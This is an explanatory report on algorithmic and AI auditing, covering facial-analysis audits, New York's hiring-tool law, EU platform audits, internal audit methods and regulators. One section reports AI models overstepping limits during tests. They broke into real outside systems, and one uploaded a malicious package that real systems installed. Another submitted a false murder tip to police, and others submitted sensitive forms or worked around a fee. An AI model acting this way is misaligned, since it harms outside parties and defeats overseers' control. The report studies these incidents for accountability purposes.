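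All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. They misclassified between 21% and 35% of these women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A company that looked only at its overall error rate could have missed the gap.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

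| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies cut their error rates by 18 to 30 percentage points. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, were still about as inaccurate as the named companies had been at the start. If the whole industry had been getting better, these two should have improved as well, so the comparison suggests that the audit prompted at least part of the change.

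"Actionable Auditing" can't prove that being publicly named led companies to improve, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in the first audit. Those two may also have improved, from even higher error rates. There were only five companies, and the researchers didn't choose at random which ones to name. The named companies' results varied a lot, with IBM's error rate after the audit closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. And because the follow-up used the same photographs, a company could have improved more on portraits of politicians than on faces in general.

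A company can also dispute an audit, as Amazon did. It objected that the researchers had tested gender classification, not the face matching that police forces used. Amazon suspended police use of its face-matching software in June 2020, but it did so during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, which put far more pressure on it than an academic paper could.

No law set a maximum error rate for this software, so a compliance audit would have had little to check. Buolamwini and Gebru judged it by the ethical standard that a product should work about equally well for everyone. *Gender Shades* is therefore among the better evidence that an audit based on an ethical standard can find faults the law doesn't cover. But it left open whether anyone should sell software that guesses people's gender, a question that better accuracy doesn't answer. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire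 the feature.

### Which audits led to consequences?

Few audits have had this much effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They looked for consequences such as a changed product, a fine or a new policy, and found them for only some audits.

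Academic audits often ended with publication. Researchers measured and described a bias but rarely demanded a specific change. Only 14% of the abstracts of studies that audited a product, model or algorithm included the word "accountability". Exceptions included an audit that led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset.

Audits by journalists had the most effect. Birhane and colleagues examined two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, whose investigations helped bring about new regulation and lawsuits. In one case, a settlement with the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. In another, an algorithm for allocating donated livers was abandoned after journalists showed that it favoured rich, urban patients.

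Campaign groups and their lawyers also won changes, often in court. Foxglove, a British non-profit, helped end the use of one algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams and another that sorted visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. These cases are weaker evidence about companies, because the defendants were public bodies, which have legal duties to citizens that a software vendor may not have.

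The effects of audits by consultancies were mostly unclear. HireVue, a hiring-software company, commissioned an audit of a single assessment and later stopped using facial analysis. But it announced the change only after a privacy group had complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission.

A hired reviewer can still be useful after an authority has intervened. Under Facebook's settlement with the Department of Justice over biased advertising, the consulting firm Guidehouse acted as the independent reviewer. The settlement gave Guidehouse a specific promise to check and the department a reason to read the result.

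Birhane and colleagues find that neither the timing of an audit nor whether the auditor is under contract is the main influence on its results. The audit's goal, target, scope and communication seem to matter more. They class any auditor under contract as "internal", including firms that others would call third-party. These auditors may fail to persuade managers to act, while companies can ignore uninvited auditors, dispute their methods or retaliate. An audit that named a particular product and asked for a particular remedy was harder to dismiss.

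The review is biased towards audits with publicly known effects, which is hard to avoid with its method. Outside academia, it covers prominent organisations, which are often prominent because their audits had an effect. Journalists' and campaigners' successes also make the news, whereas a consultancy's client may quietly fix a product under a confidentiality agreement. Raji co-wrote both this review and *Actionable Auditing*, so they are not fully independent evidence for the value of naming companies.

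### What New York's auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants.

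The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool accepts or rejects applicants, or the share of each group that scored above the median if the tool gives scores. They then turn these rates into impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

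An auditor could follow the city's formula correctly and still miss a disparity, because the formula uses the median score as its cutoff and an employer may use a higher one. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which looks fair. But suppose the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 140 men and 60 women. The selection rates are then 14% and 6%, and the ratio is 0.43.

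Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the city only requires employers to report the figure. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. However, rejected applicants or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) might use the figure against the employer under other discrimination laws.

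Employers therefore have a reason not to publish. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost of not publishing is about $11,000, far less than a federal discrimination case could cost.

### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' results, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

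The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one.

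The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. But a later, much broader search also found few audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year that the employer uses the tool.

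The published results may also be unusually good. In the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market would fall below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the study began, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

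For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it left key terms unclear. Auditors also told them that the necessary data was hard to get. Most employers rent their tools from software vendors, which usually control the models and their training data, but the law places duties on the employers and not on the vendors.

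### How much can the published audits show?

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger sample had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the low count in the earlier study, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if even one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons involving race or ethnicity rather than sex alone.

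Many of the ratios are less certain than they look, because applicants don't have to state their sex or race. Information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. The effect can be large. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would lie between these limits:

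- If the tool rejected all 50, the rate is 45 / 150 = 0.30, and the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.
- If the tool passed all 50, the rate is 95 / 150 = 0.63, and the ratio is 0.63 / 0.50 = 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could in principle be below 0.8. That result assumes that all the unidentified applicants belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. Even 28% is too high for a published ratio of 0.85 to be reassuring.

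Some audits contained little information about the tool. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows if there are too few real records. One auditor used a random number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores will usually be about equal across groups, whatever the real tool does. The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

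Companies and auditors nonetheless made strong claims. One software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. These are clear examples of audit-washing, though some of the audits may have fully complied with the law.

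### Enforcement, and what changed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used it. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same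 companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The second review resembled the back-checks in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. It suggests that a public authority may not notice a poor audit just because it receives the audit or can read it.

The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it.

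Local Law 144 has not produced evidence that discrimination in hiring has fallen, and it is unknown whether applicants are better off. An employer that drops a biased tool may return to recruiters who are more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure bias in recruiters' decisions. The law also doesn't create a central archive of audits, and some employers overwrite last year's report with the new one, so researchers can't easily track a tool's impact ratios over time.

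### The EU's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act gives hired auditors more power and their findings more weight. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They choose their own auditors, and large accounting and consulting firms produced most of the first reports, published in late 2024.

The auditors check whether a platform meets each of its legal duties, from handling complaints to assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation algorithms create. Their conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, so the share of platforms with negative opinions is a poor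 measure of how well they comply.

If the overall opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give reasons and describe any other measures it has taken. It must later publish the audit and its response. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so an auditor's finding may lead to a far larger penalty than any New York's employers face.

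Auditors have a weaker standard to apply here, because a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it identifies, and the Digital Services Act can't specify what that means for every algorithm. One auditor might accept a documented procedure for protecting teenagers from harmful videos, while another might want evidence that teenagers now see fewer of them. AstraZeneca's auditors had a similar problem with the company's promise to "endeavour" to use inclusive data.

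It is also hard to tell which changes the audits caused, because the Commission investigates platforms itself. It opened its case against the social network X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, and fined the company €120 million two years later. A platform that changes a feature after a bad audit may be responding to the auditor, to an investigation or to the fear of one.

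*Addressing the regulatory gap* relays a warning about "audit capture", in which platforms use their market power over the firms that audit them. The Act provides a partial safeguard by letting approved ("vetted") researchers apply for access to platforms' data. These researchers have no contract to lose and could find harms that a hired auditor overlooked or played down. The paper argues for extending this access to campaign groups and journalists, which would make sense since their investigations have often had results.

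### Publicity, a clear yardstick and consequences

The audits that changed products tended to share three features: the public learned which company was at fault, the fault was easy to state in terms of a clear standard, and someone could punish the company for ignoring it.

*Gender Shades* fully met the first two conditions. Anyone could understand that a product failed on a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. No regulator backed the audit, but customers could choose a competitor, and software companies care about their reputation among engineers. This was enough to get a quick response from Microsoft and a partial one from IBM. In the Facebook housing case, journalists provided the publicity, anti-discrimination law provided the standard, and the Department of Justice could take the company to court.

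Local Law 144's audits are hard to find, its formula has no pass mark, and its regulator rarely looked for employers that published nothing. These weaknesses make each other worse, because an employer with a bad result gains almost nothing by publishing it.

So few cases can't show how much each condition contributes, especially since the conditions usually occur together. The Gujarat experiment suggests that publicity may be the least necessary of the three, since plants there cut their emissions even though the auditors reported to the pollution board rather than the public. Publicity probably matters most where no authority is willing or able to act, as was true for most of the uninvited auditors.

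New York may soon provide a better test. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department that enforces Local Law 144 has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If many more employers start publishing audits while the law stays the same, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. If employers instead say the law doesn't cover their tools, the city will have to change its definition of covered tools.

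## When does an internal audit do better?

A company's own auditors can test a product before it goes on sale, whereas the outside audits that changed facial analysis software examined products that customers were already using. Deborah Raji and Timnit Gebru, who helped expose flaws in those products from outside, later co-wrote a procedure for internal audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), the paper that sets out the procedure, argues that outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has already harmed people and can usually see only its outputs.

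### The case for auditing from inside

Internal auditors can read the code and training data, and can question the people who made each decision. If a hiring tool favours one group, an internal auditor could check earlier versions to find out which change caused it. The findings can also persuade managers to abandon a product before launch, although the auditors can only advise them.

The software industry adds arguments about cost and secrecy. In 2024 the trade association BSA opposed compulsory third-party audits until there are international standards for them. BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* makes four main points:

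- A company's employees may already have the knowledge needed to assess its product, while few outsiders understand complex AI systems.
- Handing trade secrets and personal data to an auditor creates new ways for them to leak.
- Small companies may be unable to afford outside auditors but could use their existing staff.
- AI auditing lacks agreed standards and strong oversight of auditors, both of which financial auditing has.

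BSA also quotes the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which found internal evaluations "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations". The agency still recommended third-party requirements for high-risk uses, so it evidently thought outside auditing could mature.

BSA speaks for companies that would have to pay for compulsory audits and live with the results. Some of its points are also weaker now. The ISO standard for certification bodies was a draft when BSA wrote but is now final, and auditors can work on a company's premises without taking data away. The shortage of qualified outsiders is still a problem, as the Illinois law shows.

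However, BSA mostly defends internal impact assessments, which a product team can complete about its own work. A small company that saves money by using its existing staff may have nobody outside that team to do the assessment, so the cheapest internal checks are likely to be the least independent.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues call their procedure SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An "artifact" here is a document. The procedure uses the company's own AI principles as its baseline, which makes this an ethics-based audit.

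| Stage | Main documents |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and statement of principles; ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | List of the people involved; maps of the system and its development; review of past design records; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents; model cards; datasheets |
| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of ethical risks |
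| Reflection | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

The worked example involves an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants a tool that screens reports of possible child abuse. The other runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

During scoping, the auditors establish what each product is for and whom it could affect. They bring in independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers can't always see their own assumptions. At worst, the photo booth excludes or dissatisfies a customer, whereas a bad screening tool could lead to a child's death.

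In the mapping stage, the auditors identify and interview the people who made each decision. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. A false alarm from the screening tool might cause a family that could have recovered to be separated, and a missed case might leave a child in danger. The smile detector might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

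The auditors then collect the product team's documents. A model card describes what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write them, which few outsiders could do. In the example, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the smile detector's training photographs were 45 or younger.

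In the testing stage, the auditors choose inputs that seem likely to cause the failures they listed. They might give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether details associated with race or income affect its predictions. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low, based on how likely and how severe it is.

Finally, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The photo booth could go ahead once the team has trained the model on more varied faces and made the automatic shutter optional. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors keep the documents in a design history file, a practice borrowed from the medical device industry. An outside auditor could also use this file.

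Both clients are invented, so the example can't show whether a real manager would give up a profitable contract on an auditor's advice. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how equal a system's performance across groups must be. They suggest that companies could set thresholds for ethical risks as safety engineers do for physical ones. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so they knew how product teams operate, but their employer had an interest in checking its own products.

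### The three lines model

SMACTR is for auditing one product at a time. An internal audit department can also examine whether the company's whole system for managing risk works. Its place in the company comes from the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied to AI. At an AI developer, the lines might look like this:

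1. The teams that build and release models manage the risks of their own work.
2. Specialists in risk, security and compliance advise those teams, set limits and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Suppose a developer's policy requires a test for biological weapons risk before each release. The model's builders run the test, and risk specialists set the threshold and review the result. The internal auditor checks whether the test took place before every release, whether anyone relaxed the threshold to meet a launch date, and whether the board heard about it. The auditor can find that staff skipped the test without knowing how to design a better one. The White House accord calls for similar layers, including an independent board committee.

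*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) gives several reasons for creating one. Models can develop dangerous abilities that no one predicts or notices. Developers find it hard to stop a released model from causing harm, models can spread quickly, and the risks are difficult to assess. Developers also did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. Most of these reasons support any competent audit, internal or external. The apparent poor risk management is the best argument for an internal one, because someone who only tests the finished model can't see whether staff followed the company's procedures.

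Schuett also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, can be captured by senior management, and works only if the auditors can recognise ineffective practices. The friction is partly deliberate. Raji and colleagues describe audit work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is not how most AI companies develop products.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices, such as how much technical information auditors need and how often they should audit. One difficult choice is whether to use employees, who may pose less risk to company secrets, or contractors, who may be more independent. The paper draws mainly on other high-stakes industries because frontier developers have little experience with internal audit.

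### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show that a company can learn a lot by examining its own records, but may start doing so late. Its models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests built by a contractor, Irregular. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In a separate case, a model filed a false tip about a murder.

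| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident |
| A fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | Staff were collecting records for METR |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | A further internal review |

Inside access was essential to discovering the break-ins because the evidence was in Anthropic's test transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed them. An outsider who tested only the released models would probably never have learned of them either.

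Anthropic's staff could also investigate the causes. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. For a report published in September, Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor without the transcript could not have run this experiment.

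Anthropic already had access, but it did not begin its search until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day, the earliest from April. A routine audit of whether the tests were cut off from the internet might have caught the problem months earlier.

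The July search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. Staff came across the missing set of transcripts while preparing material for METR's outside investigation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The outside investigation had therefore improved the internal one before METR published any findings.

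Anthropic's first explanation also understated its models' role in the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. Six weeks later it blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself publicly, although it knew by then that METR would be reading the same transcripts.

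In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites or working around a fee to reach data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website, filling in the form as if it might know something about the case.

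Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, according to the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also provided facts that could not have been in Anthropic's transcripts: the website had flagged the tip as spam, the tip never reached the centre that vets tips, and nobody had breached police systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their own records.

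Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police records support this for Philadelphia, but Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its report, partly at their request, so the public mostly has to take its word for the others. News coverage doesn't solve this when the company is the reporters' only source. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, attributes its account of the July incidents to Anthropic. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, reported an incident from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figures.

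Anthropic presented this work as its own investigations, not as audits by a separate department that reports to the board. The incidents are therefore better evidence about inside access than about the three lines model. They are also limited to those that Anthropic found and chose to publish.

### Can staff judge their own managers?

The main objection to internal audit is that the auditors work for the people they judge. A manager who dislikes a finding may be able to dismiss the auditor or block their promotion. Outsiders seldom see the report, so they can't tell whether the auditor softened it. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management".

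A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. In October 2026, three former safety employees alleged that the company had used pretexts to fire them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who believe the former employees may be more careful about what they write down.

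Executives have less power over a head of internal audit who reports to the board, if a board committee appoints them, sets their pay and has to approve their dismissal. But board members may be close to the chief executive, and they usually depend on managers for much of what they know about the company. They also have a duty to the company, so a frank report to the board may never reach customers or the public.

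Outside review of an internal audit can give the public more confidence in it. For example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. Reviewing internal work takes outsiders far less time than a full audit, and publishing the reviews lets readers see where the reviewers disagree with the company.

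An outside review of a company's own report is limited by what the company gives the reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can spot a weak argument, but they would struggle to notice an incident that the company had missed. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in because METR was going to examine the transcripts, which is a good reason to let outside reviewers see a company's records as well as its report.

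## When does a regulator or public body do better?

METR could see Anthropic's records because Anthropic agreed to show them. A public authority with the right legal powers can order a company to hand over evidence and fine it for refusing. It may also be able to make the company fix a fault, while a hired auditor can only recommend a fix. The authority's auditors earn the same salary whatever they report, and they don't need the company to hire them again.

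Governments also hold information that most private auditors lack. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot could help build a nuclear weapon has to know which of its answers are correct and dangerous. Much of that knowledge is secret, but officials with security clearance can use it to judge the answers.

But public bodies compete for specialists with AI companies that pay far more, and rules on hiring and purchasing slow them down. Politicians can cut their budgets or press them to be lenient with a company that promises jobs. Poor public auditing can also go unnoticed. New York City's enforcement department, for example, overlooked most of the problems that the State Comptroller's staff later found in the same hiring audits.

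### Three steps for choosing an auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

The possible auditors are public bodies, outsiders whom a public body appoints, outsiders whom the auditee selects, and the auditee's own staff. Stein and colleagues suggest that policymakers choose among them in three steps:

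1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is critical if the possible harm is severe or hard to predict, if the company's claims are costly to check, or if the auditor must handle sensitive information. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one. The auditee should choose the auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Decide who can do the work efficiently. This depends on how many audits the industry needs and how rare the necessary skills are. If there are many audits and they don't involve sensitive information, private auditors can do them.
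3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, resources, skills and access best fit those needs.

Public bodies judge the evidence in cybersecurity audits of nuclear plants, because an attack could be catastrophic and the auditors handle restricted information. They share the work of collecting that evidence with the plants' own staff. By contrast, private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, because a faulty device usually does little harm and there are too many kinds for a public body to examine them all.

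Stein and colleagues describe how these systems divide the work, but they didn't measure which arrangements find more faults. They assume that a system works well if the type of auditor suits the risk. They also acknowledge that history and politics shaped the systems, so a common arrangement isn't necessarily a good one. The three steps give policymakers sensible reasons for choosing an arrangement, but they don't prove that it will work.

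### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Stein and colleagues excluded audits of individual products from their study, so applying the steps to a hiring tool goes slightly beyond the study's scope. The table compares auditing such a tool with testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

| | Hiring tool | Frontier model's weapons-related abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Serious for applicants, but familiar | Possibly catastrophic, and hard to predict |
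| Cost of checking | Fairly low, if the records are good | High, because tests need experts and deep access |
| Sensitive information | Personal data and trade secrets | Details that could help an attacker |
| Number of audits | Potentially thousands | Few, because there are few developers |
| Skills | Fairly common | Rare |
| Suitable auditor | A private firm under public oversight | A public body, or experts it appoints |

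New York City tried roughly the arrangement that the steps suggest for hiring tools. Its main problems were weak oversight and unclear definitions, which a different type of auditor wouldn't have solved. But step 1 is a reason to be more cautious than the city was, because auditors told Schiff and colleagues that even algorithmic bias has no agreed tests. Until such tests exist, employers probably shouldn't choose their own auditors.

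The number of hiring audits also depends on whom the law covers. Many employers rent the same software, so a regulator that audited vendors could perhaps do much of the auditing itself. It would still miss faults that come from how an employer uses the tool, such as a cut-off set far above the median score.

The best auditor for a frontier model depends on what the audit checks. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need access to the model's internals and involve sensitive information. They think private auditors under public oversight could check the developer's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard black-box tests.

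One suggestion is that the public body's test team could include senior staff from the developer. The testers would need their knowledge, but giving the developer's staff a say in the verdict would remove much of the independence that justified a public audit.

Public bodies can feasibly test frontier models because there are so few developers, but they would need a lot of people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff, and that gathering evidence on a single threat could occupy up to a dozen. They call these figures rough and base them on the size of the US industry in 2024, so the need is probably greater now.

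### The Information Commissioner's audits of hiring software

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. Its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed staff. They made 296 recommendations, and according to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest.

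Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics. Others guessed people's gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and didn't always tell them. Vendors used the guesses to check their tools for bias, but the ICO found them too inaccurate for this and often unlawful. One company said it kept profiles for a year, but it restarted that year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. An auditor who only calculated impact ratios would have missed this.

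The high acceptance rate can't be compared directly with the survey in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, where most auditors had made recommendations that companies didn't carry out, because a company that accepts a recommendation has only promised to act. The ICO later checked progress at certain companies where significant risks remained and confirmed that they had started work on its recommendations. It did not report whether the tools then treated applicants any better.

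The companies had also agreed to be audited, so the worst vendors may not have taken part. The published case studies are anonymous, so applicants can't tell which tools had the faults. Companies that gave feedback rated the audits at least 9 out of 10 for improving their understanding and helping them reduce risks. These ratings suggest that the advice was useful, but they don't show whether the ICO was strict.

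The ICO then turned to employers. Its *Recruitment rewired*, from March 2026, draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 of them. Many were probably letting software make decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement. The law requires safeguards for such decisions, and these employers did not seem to have them. *Key findings*, from the same work, adds that many employers hadn't fully assessed whether the results were biased. The ICO named no employers, did not study what happened to applicants, and described the exercise as "not an audit or investigation".

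The ICO relied on cooperation in both projects. Its record is good evidence that companies will listen to a regulator, but not good evidence of what compulsory audits would achieve.

### The Dutch audit office

National audit offices check how governments spend money and run public services, and some now examine algorithms too. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms, each at a different public organisation. It judged them against basic requirements it had drawn up the year before in consultation with government organisations.

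For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose the algorithms itself, considering their effect on citizens and businesses, the risk of irresponsible use and the field in which they were used. AstraZeneca's auditors, by contrast, had to rely on the company's business areas to identify projects.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that only three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

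The Court named the organisations and sent its report to both houses of parliament. The minister for digital government promptly began working with the organisations on the problems. But the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with the minister's plans. An audit office can embarrass an agency, but it depends on ministers and parliament to make the agency change.

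The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The 2022 audit did not solve the wider problem. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported a later review in which the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) described faults in the probation service's tools for judging whether prisoners might reoffend. The service was not among the nine organisations audited in 2022. Auditing a few algorithms well can improve them, but other agencies may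 carry on as before.

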